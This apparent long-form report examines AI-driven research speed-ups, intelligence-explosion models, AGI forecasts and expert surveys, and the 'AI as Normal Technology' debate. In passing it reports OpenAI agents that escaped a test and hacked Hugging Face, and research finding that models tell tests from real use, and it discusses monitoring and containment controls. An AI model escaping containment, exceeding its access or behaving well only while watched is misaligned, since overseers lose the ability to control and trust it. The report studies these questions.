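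Anthropic argues that great ideas are rare and that most AI progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If choosing a research direction is 5% of the work and AI does the rest almost instantly, research could go up to 20 times as fast, even if no AI is good at choosing directions. This assumes that the people choosing directions can keep up with the results and that there is enough computing power for all the experiments.

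### What would make it an explosion

Whether a feedback loop explodes depends on how each improvement affects the next. A common model is

rate of improvement = k × (ability)^r

where k sets the initial speed and r measures how strongly ability feeds back. If r is 1, growth is exponential, so ability doubles at regular intervals. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time, and ability reaches infinity on a particular date. With r = 2, k = 1 per year and a starting ability of 1, ability reaches 2 after six months, 4 after nine months, 8 after ten and a half, and infinity after a year.

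The philosopher Toby Ord calls this last case *singular* growth in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Hardly anyone thinks that ability would really become infinite. Something left out of the model must slow the process down before the date when ability becomes infinite in the model.

Recent economic models suggest how r could exceed 1 even with a fixed number of chips. If AI doubles the efficiency of AI software, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Two things weaken the effect: researchers duplicate one another's work, and ideas get harder to find. The exponent is therefore

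r = 1 + returns to extra researchers − rate at which ideas get harder to find

and growth is singular if the returns are larger than the rate.

Ord objects that these models treat improvement as continuous, whereas each real loop takes time because the next system has to be designed, trained and put to work. He calls the time each loop takes the *generation time*. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into any period. Each adds a finite amount, so ability can't become infinite in that period, however large the gains are.

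These examples all start with an ability of 2:

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential: ability doubles in each one-year generation | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Faster than exponential: ability squares in each one-year generation | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| Singular: ability doubles each time, and each generation takes half as long as the last | 4 | Infinite | – |

The last row works like an example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. If no generation can take less than three months, growth becomes exponential after the fourth doubling, with ability multiplying by 16 every year.

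Ord thinks something similar is plausible in practice. Growth would speed up while AI shortened the time between generations, continue at a fast exponential rate once that time could get no shorter, and level off as AI approached some limit. Amodei wants a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next. This would set a minimum time between generations, allowing at most four to six generations of frontier models a year.

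Progress could be very fast even without a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the growth curve, developers would make a decade's progress every year. It would also be hard to tell whether growth was heading for a singularity. Monthly gains of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would look like the approach to one, even though growth that continued in that pattern would never become infinite. The outcome depends on later growth, and especially on how generation times change. Ord suggests governments could require developers to report those times.

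### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, accepts that AI is improving AI but expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, written before the models of summer 2026, he gives three reasons why the loop should lose energy as it turns:

- **Narrow goals.** Agents are good at improving one score, whereas building a leading model means making many changes work together without spoiling anything else.
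- **Too many similar workers.** Thousands of copies of a model tend to have the same ideas. A researcher can usefully direct three or four agents, but few could think of 300 good tasks a day.
- **Scarce resources.** People will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing power, and they will argue about it.

The shadow evaluations support the first reason. The study by Chen and colleagues gives mixed evidence on the second. Its agents had similar ideas, with 98% of their methods for reducing sycophancy relying on the same basic technique, but their scores kept rising even as the variety of their ideas stayed flat or fell slightly. Sharing results also seemed to help. In a single trial without sharing, the agents closed 17% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 23%. Similarity among workers may be less of a handicap when they are refining a method that already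 works than when they are looking for a new one.

Lambert doubts that more refinement will produce the next big change in how AI works, such as models that keep learning on the job. Even if he is right, he could still be underestimating the feedback loop, because the improvements he does expect would keep making research faster. He also allows that AI might soon be able to replace most remote workers, so his is mainly an argument against a sudden leap to superintelligence.

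### Whether computing power sets the pace

An idea for a better model is of little use until someone tests it, and testing requires chips. The economic models behind r include the computing power needed to run AI researchers but not what their experiments use. If experiments are the bottleneck, even a million brilliant researchers would spend most of their time waiting to run them.

Pachocki gives some support to this view. He regards most new algorithms as discoveries made on the way to larger models, and says that meaningful progress on them tends to go with access to computing power. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage was much smaller in small models, which also supports this view. An automated researcher that could run only small experiments might have underrated the transformer.

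OpenAI's records show strong demand for chips among its researchers. In August the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power used for their reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. The average number of experiments per researcher reached a record that month, but OpenAI had many more chips than in 2025, so its AI agents can't explain all of the increase.

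Other evidence suggests that computing power is not yet the main limit. The agents in the shadow evaluations failed with money left over, and the agents used by Chen and colleagues found good methods with half an hour on one chip. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments, although the experiments that matter tend to get larger as the models do. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as AI removes other bottlenecks. If it does, the developer with the most chips would gain the most from the loop, and a race to automate research would depend even more on building data centres.

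## Forecasts and surveys of experts

Nobody can measure how long AI will take to automate AI research, so people who worry about a race rely on forecasts. These are informed guesses, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to check how accurate such guesses are.

### How *AI 2027* reached its dates

The best-known forecast is a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, published it that April. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research because it wants to beat both China and its American rivals. Its systems pass four milestones in 2027:

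| Milestone | Date in the story | Speed of AI software research, compared with humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: matches the best engineer, but much faster and cheaper | March | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for all AI research | August | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | November | 250 times |
| Superintelligence | December | 2,000 times |

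Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive, one of which extended the trend in METR's time horizons. When they wrote, the best model could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time, and they assumed that this horizon would double every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 250 hours, or 1.5 months of work, which was ten doublings away. If the pace held steady, those doublings would take 45 months, until December 2028.

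But they also gave a 40% to 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last. In that case, ten doublings would take 29 months and end in August 2027, and any number of doublings would fit into 45 months. Lifland thought the necessary horizon was ten years of work, which AI would reach in 2031 at a steady pace and in early 2028 at the accelerating one, leaving out several smaller adjustments. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the doublings speed up, and there was little data on that.

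The other method started from the date when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then added time for everything the test leaves out, such as handling huge codebases and working without feedback. Lifland's estimates for these gaps add up to about 42 months at the 2024 pace of progress. The model then shortened the timeline to account for AI speeding up its own development. A bug in the code exaggerated this effect and made the median date about nine months too early.

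In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) guessed that human researchers working towards the later milestones without AI's help would typically need four years for the first step, 19 for the second and 95 for the third. With the speed-ups in the table, that century of work would take about a year. But given a superhuman coder in March 2027, their 80% range for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

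Both forecasts assume that neither governments nor companies slow development. *AI 2027* therefore shows, at most, how soon superintelligence might arrive if companies race, and is not evidence that competition makes them race.

The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later, and many readers mistook 2027 for the median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and that the team kept 2027 partly because "it would be annoying to change". For the superhuman coder alone, Jurkovic's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, using similar methods, arrived at 2033.

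### Later, then sooner

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the median dates that two of the forecasters have given for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
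| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | 2035 |

In 2021, two people who followed AI closely gave forecasts for the arrival of advanced AI that were 31 years apart. One of them, Lifland, revised his forecast more than the other did in the years that followed. Both moved their forecasts later during 2025, and several newspapers reported that people predicting catastrophe from AI had lost confidence.

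In 2026 the forecasts reversed direction and moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that by April, Kokotajlo's median for an *automated coder*, an AI that a company would give up all its human programmers to keep, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The big change came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

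Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's help alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

They deserve credit for changing their minds publicly in both directions. But they changed their forecast a lot because of one estimate about one company, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. They also couldn't determine why their own model had been so wrong. Simple extrapolations of other trends, such as how much of its research Anthropic has automated, gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Those trends overlap heavily, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

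### Scoring the story against events

The forecasters have graded themselves twice, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and, that August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Some of the clearer results are:

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company in 2025 | About $20 billion |
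| The leader is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | October 2025 |
| The leader is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals | Zero to two months |
| Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | About right |
| China's government merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it |

In February the forecasters judged that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this figure came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the forecasters' own estimate, AI's boost to research was only 17% of what they had predicted. In August they raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%, and in November they estimated that AI's boost to research was five months ahead of their forecast.

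A quantity that goes from far behind to ahead in nine months is either changing very fast or hard to measure, and probably both. Time horizons give a less dramatic picture. A typical run of the original forecasting model that matches the story's dates has an 80% horizon of about three work weeks by the end of 2026. The best AI model's estimated horizon in early September was 26.7 hours, which is less than one work week.

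So far, the story has understated the race between American companies, which are closer together than it predicted, and overstated the race between countries.

### Asking the researchers

*AI 2027* reflects the views of a few people. Surveys cover many more, though many of those contacted don't respond. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked 549 people when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and 170 (31%) replied. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2040.

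The survey drew replies from 65% of the people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence and 29% of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. The median date respondents gave for human-level AI was 2040 among the conference attendees and 2050 among the most-cited researchers. The median probability they gave for superintelligence within 30 years after that was 90% among the attendees and 50% among the researchers. Self-selection may explain part of the difference, since people who choose to attend a conference on human-level AI tend to believe in it.

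The research group AI Impacts ran a much larger survey in autumn 2023 and published it as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. It contacted researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, took part. It asked some participants, chosen at random, when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked the others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

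These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation at about the same time as they can do every task. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups can't explain a gap of 69 years. Perhaps "occupation" made people think of everything a surgeon or teacher does, while "task" made them think of something a computer might plausibly do. Since a change of wording moved the date so far, neither year is very reliable.

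The change over time is more informative because the wording stayed the same. In the survey a year earlier, before ChatGPT came out, the two dates were 2060 and 2164.

### The newest panels

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025), that answers new questions every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people in industry and think-tank staff. It also surveyed 58 *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, and 1,022 members of the public.

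Experts in that wave gave about a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million reward. Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, 14 months after the experts answered.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of AGI collected between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every desk-based occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying these by 80%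 gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance of something at least as capable by the end of 2027. The definitions differ, and the panel's requires a product on sale, but that can't account for a gap of decades, so one group is badly wrong.

The panel's record on short-term questions is a reason to doubt its forecasts. Experts predicted that the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. If the September estimate is roughly right, AI reached eight hours within four months.

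The experts' long-range dates may not be equally wrong, because METR's tasks are software, where AI is strongest, while the panel's AGI must also outperform lawyers and managers. But the experts answered before the models of summer 2026, and anyone who cites 2050 as current expert opinion should mention that timing.

An early summary of the panel's results gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the institute had asked panellists what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid, and the average answer was 23%. A panellist could give that answer because they were certain the panel would split that way, or because they saw a 23% chance of complete agreement. The institute corrected its wording after readers pointed out the error.

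### Company leaders and sceptics

Several confident predictions have come due:

| Who | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer, 2016 | AI will outperform radiologists within five years, so stop training them | Wrong; hospitals still need them |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta, 2022 | No model trained only on text will learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table | Wrong within about a year |
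| Musk, 2024 | AI will be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | Arguable |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Wrong on the date |

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one of five settled predictions as correct, the one about a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It grades Altman's and Amodei's predictions as misses. That is a little harsh on Altman, since programmers were using coding agents heavily by late 2025. Amodei was wrong about the world's code, but Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code by May 2026. For Anthropic, he was off by about a year, which is small compared with the decades separating the surveys.

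The Ledger selects the most prominent predictions, and five is a very small sample. The annual State of AI Report has a longer record. It made 69 predictions between 2018 and 2025, each for the following year. Of these, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 did not.

The most important predictions are not yet settled. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at around 6%. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes 6% look low, at least for mathematics. But the models' poor results on open-ended research suggest that AI is still some way from matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields, and only a few months remain. When *AI 2027* came out, Hassabis, like Altman and Amodei, had predicted AGI within five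 years, so his prediction runs until 2030.

Altman set nearer targets in October 2025, saying that OpenAI aimed to have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a true AI researcher by March 2028. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents could finish a little under half of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Whether this met the first target depends on how capable an intern is expected to be.

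Sceptics have also had to revise their views. In October 2025 Karpathy told Patel that useful agents would take about a decade to build, which FutureSearch (2025) took as support for its later forecast dates. Within about two months, by his own account, he had gone from writing most of his code to having agents write 80% of it. His doubts about agents that can learn a whole job have held up better.

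### Which way the errors run

Forecasters have often underestimated scores on technical tests. In a contest that started in 2021, they expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, to be about 13% by mid-2022, but it was 50%. Lifland, who took part, wrote that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress. Cotra's forecast for 2026 looked too cautious within two months.

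Forecasters have also overestimated progress. In a survey for 2025, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, but the actual score was 81%. The same forecasters predicted only about half of AI companies' actual revenue. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having thought that a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025 was quite possible, but progress turned out to be only somewhat faster than usual. A forecaster who corrected for past underestimates at the start of 2025 would have overshot, and then, after correcting for 2025, would have been far too low in 2026.

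Commercial interest pushes company leaders towards early dates, because investors pay for growth that seems close. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts their claims with the panel's slower forecasts. Outsiders have reputations to protect too, whether they are a group that became famous for a forecast of 2027 or an academic who has called AI hype for a decade. Access to unreleased models probably helps company leaders more with forecasts for the next year than for the next ten.

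Shifting definitions of AGI make forecasts and expert surveys harder to judge. The most useful forecasts name a test, a score and a date, though people rarely care about the test score itself.

Forecasts can also affect the race they describe. The writer Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that superintelligence would come partly because people would do whatever it took to build it first. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this idea through later predictions and finds that believing transformative AI is imminent itself creates pressure to build it first.

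## AI in use, and the case that it is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think most forecasts of AGI track the wrong thing, because a new level of ability changes little until people put it to use, and that takes decades. They make this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They think such a technology can transform society, but gradually, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs.

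### Four stages, each with its own brake

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through firms, professions and institutions after its invention. In the slides for a World Bank talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan splits it into early adoption and adaptation, and uses programming as an example:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
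| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of whether it helps people work | Models are less reliable than they are capable |
| Early adoption | People make simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn; mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Every team has its own tailor-made software | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and habits have to change |

The last stage is the slowest. When electricity arrived, factory owners swapped their steam engines for electric motors and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after owners had rearranged whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

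The need for safety also slows AI's practical use. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but that took two decades because developers can't let a car crash a million times to learn. Medicine has similar problems. A sepsis-prediction tool from the health software company Epic did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its clues was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the illness.

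### Control without alignment

Bostrom compared humanity's future with that of gorillas, whose fate depends on a more intelligent species. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters rather than intelligence. They argue that people owe their power mostly to knowledge and tools, since our ancestors had much the same brains but far less power. They see AI as another such tool, so they consider the fair comparison to be between AI acting alone and people using AI.

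They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but not that capability has to bring power. Alignment researchers want to make sure that a very powerful AI has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from becoming that powerful, using methods that engineers already know:

- audit a system before and during its use, and monitor it for unusual behaviour;
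- give it only the access it needs for its task;
- build circuit breakers that stop it automatically, and make its actions reversible;
- have simpler, more reliable systems supervise complex ones.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues against requiring a person to approve every action an AI system takes, because that person would either approve actions without checking them or lose out to a competitor with a less safe system.

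Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to test AI in minor roles before trusting it with important ones. They argue that a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would not be given more important work. This is persuasive for systems that fail visibly, but less so for one that behaves well only while people are watching. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and think AI can also help to detect it.

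They mainly recommend *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm, whatever its source. Examples include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better defences for hospitals and power grids. They oppose *nonproliferation*, which tries to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because it concentrates power and fails badly once someone leaks a model. They admit that some of their own proposals, such as encouraging openly released models, would make a superintelligence harder to control if one appeared.

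### What "normal" doesn't rule out

The word has misled many readers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be capable of serious harm, including:

- entrenched bias and discrimination;
- mass job losses in some occupations, worse working conditions and greater inequality;
- concentrated power, mass surveillance and stronger authoritarian governments;
- a weaker free press, less social trust and damage to democracy.

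"AI as Normal Technology" describes these risks as unlikely to threaten humanity's existence but still extremely serious, and compares them with the exploitation and upheaval of the Industrial Revolution. It also treats accidents and terrorism as serious risks. It leaves out military AI, a large omission given how much of the talk about a race with China concerns military power.

Some people object to the label "normal technology". *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* points to an interview in which Narayanan seems to imagine chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI, which does not sound normal. Watters (2026) makes a different objection in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk to educators that argues against accepting AI as normal at all.

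### Their answer to the race argument

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that competition can make companies cut safety. It did so in American garment factories, meatpacking plants, steamboats, mines and early aviation, because the companies didn't bear the cost of the harm they caused. The race to cut safety stopped once regulation made them bear that cost. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to need similar rules, designed separately for each sector.

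They worry less about a race to build better models than about a race to use AI carelessly. Narayanan went further in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* He rejected the idea that the first country to reach AGI will collect the economic rewards, arguing that no single level of ability unlocks them. If he is right, the very large prize for winning the race loses its economic part, though perhaps not its military part.

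Their main modern example is self-driving cars:

| Company | Attitude to safety | Position in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Cautious | Best safety results, ahead of Cruise |
| Cruise | More aggressive | Had lost its licence and was about to close |
| Tesla | Aggressive | Faced lawsuits and regulators |
| Uber | Notoriously lax | Had sold its self-driving unit |

Four companies are a small sample, and Waymo also had the backing of Google's parent company. But Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, so carelessness clearly harmed the company.

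Developers may also suffer when their AI harms people who never bought it, as has partly happened with self-driving cars. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a woman whom another car had just hit. Neither victim was a customer, but the accidents seriously damaged both companies.

Self-driving car companies faced consequences for crashes because the public could see whose car was involved and regulators could take it off the road. There had also been many smaller warnings. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* attributes crashes involving Pony.ai, TuSimple and Cruise vehicles in 2021 and 2022 to faulty software.

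Regulators can be slow to act when harm is harder to trace, as they have been with social media. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this case themselves, noting that TikTok pushed its competitors towards feeds chosen by algorithms and that researchers still disagree about the damage.

Frontier AI could resemble either. The source of the harm is easy to trace when a chatbot gives a customer bad advice, but may not be after a cyberattack. American developers also need no permit to train a model, so regulators have no licence to revoke. A catastrophe would be worse still, because it might leave no careful rival to take the careless firm's customers. The self-driving example is therefore good evidence about accidents a society can survive and learn from, but poor evidence about the disaster in the race argument.

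The essay similarly argues that governments have little reason to race, because careless use of AI mostly hurts the country that allows it. It notes that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. But the 1986 Chernobyl accident spread radioactive fallout across Europe, and national borders would do even less to contain an AI agent loose on the internet.

### Trials of AI at work

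The best way to test whether AI makes people more productive is to randomize their access to it. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) did this with 96 Google engineers working on a complex task. AI cut the time they needed by about 21%, though the margin of error was wide.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Their team at METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and estimated how long each would take. The team then randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI, usually a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the tasks were fixed in advance, AI couldn't improve the result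 merely by producing more code or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

| | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' own estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A two-hour task took about 23 minutes longer with AI, though the true average slowdown could be from 2% to 39%. These programmers also had unusually little to gain from AI because they already knew their projects well, only 44% had used that code editor before, and the projects had strict quality standards. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other work or to later models.

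The programmers' mistake about their own speed may be the more lasting finding. It is a reason to be careful with surveys such as Anthropic's, in which research staff estimated that AI had quadrupled their output.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025. *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* gives the results for 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but neither result rules out a slowdown.

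By then, METR (2026) reported, more programmers were refusing to take part in the experiment because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks for that reason, which can make the measured time saving too low. Suppose AI halves the time for four of a programmer's ten equally long tasks and does nothing for the rest, saving 20% overall. If the programmer holds back three of those four, the measured saving drops to 7%.

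METR therefore called its new data unreliable. In *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026), it said AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its evidence for how much was very weak. TFD's reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to help a lot. Programmers can evidently tell to some extent where AI is useful, even if they overestimate the benefit.

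People's refusal to work without AI suggests that it helps, but the programmers in the first trial liked it even while it was slowing them down. None of these trials used the models of late 2026, and a comparison group willing to work without AI would now be hard to find.

### Adoption and jobs

In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

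*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a reply to critics of that view, gives more examples of slow adoption. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on a given day. Most American doctors used AI, but often to transcribe notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was 12% in 2024, up from 11%.

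Those figures are old, and adoption has since grown a great deal. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. That count still includes anyone who asks one question a week, so it is a poor measure of how much work AI does.

The economy had changed surprisingly little by spring 2026. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, by Kapoor and Narayanan, cites figures that the journalist Derek Thompson collected that May. They showed that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked vulnerable to AI.

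Individual professions fit the same pattern. According to Narayanan, the number of radiologists has grown since Hinton advised against training more of them, and the number of translators has stayed roughly stable although AI came close to matching them nearly a decade ago. One explanation is that people often want more of a service when it gets cheaper.

Software engineers are a harder test because they adopted AI early. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of their work. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it and taking responsibility for it. By Amdahl's law, even instant coding would then make the whole job only 1.5 times as fast. He and Kapoor also examined companies that had blamed AI for layoffs, and he says all of them had financial problems too.

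Unreliability may explain why companies keep people in these jobs. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a company could safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task. Narayanan's team found that accuracy rose sharply over about two years, while reliability, which includes this kind of consistency, rose by only five to ten percentage points.

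These data support slow diffusion, but they are weaker evidence against superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, the decisive changes happen inside one company before most of the economy has adapted, so someone who believed that scenario would also have expected ordinary unemployment figures in spring 2026. The figures predate that summer's models, and total employment can rise while beginners find it harder to get a first job.

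### Whether AI could clear its own path

A sufficiently capable AI might remove the barriers that slowed earlier technologies. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around itself, but such an AI might write the software that connects it to a company's records, learn the unwritten rules and train the staff. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion and considers recursive self-improvement the central disagreement.

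People who see AI as a normal technology argue that the main limits on what it can achieve lie outside the technology. Testing a new drug can take thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, no matter how intelligent its inventor is. Laws forbid some uses of AI, often for good reasons. Some problems can't be solved at all, such as predicting the exact weather a year ahead.

This reply works well for medicine and other heavily regulated fields, but less well for an AI company, which owns its computers, keeps records of its own work and employs some of the world's most eager adopters of AI. So AI research could change within months even if hospitals took decades to adapt.

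Competition could also weaken the barriers. A company that lets AI make more decisions may beat one that waits for human approval, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on people approving every action. They expect market forces to help keep AI under control, because badly controlled AI makes costly mistakes, but that incentive weakens as AI gets more reliable. Narayanan says that a world in which AI owns and runs companies would be a disaster for democracy and human dignity even if the AI were aligned, and that policy must prevent it. The limit on AI's power is therefore partly a political choice, and the race argument is that such choices are hard to make when rivals won't make them too.

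### Danger before anyone adopts it

The guide says that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". But the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test, so the hack did not depend on any customer adopting anything.

A defender of the thesis could reply that the agents were already in use inside OpenAI, and that ordinary containment and monitoring had failed. The damage was small, and better versions of the controls described in the essay might have prevented it. This reply is fair, but it places the necessary controls inside the laboratory, which the thesis had emphasized much less.

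Narayanan has moved some way in that direction. In a note that September, he predicted that automating every well-defined research task would not cause a sudden leap, because people would still do the work between the tasks. He thought this human bottleneck was essential for keeping control. He said "full RSI", meaning self-improvement with no people left in the process, could break that control, and that regulating it would be better than limiting computing power. He still doubts that it would lead to superintelligence, but his position on what to regulate is now fairly close to Amodei's.

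Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts the thesis that AI is a normal technology on jobs but rejects it on safety. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that criminals can use AI without waiting for the slow organisational change that diffusion usually requires, but they answer that defenders can use the same tools. Programs that search for software flaws have long outperformed unaided people, and they became a standard part of defence without being banned. Defenders can also examine their own systems more closely than an attacker can.

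The weakness is that schools, hospitals and small utilities may not fix the flaws in time. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done little to help these institutions. They think restricting a model gains at most a few months before openly available ones catch up. But a few months could matter a lot to a hospital that used them to repair its systems, and the two policies can be combined.

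Two other critics accept that change may be slow but still object to calling AI a normal technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI could alter what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, even if the labour market of 2035 is still recognisable. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sympathises with the sceptics but thinks their best arguments concern only the speed and scale of change, so AI may still be heading towards automated research and superhuman ability, but later and less evenly than the enthusiasts expect. That delay would give safety research more time, which proponents of the race argument say it lacks.

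### The predictions so far

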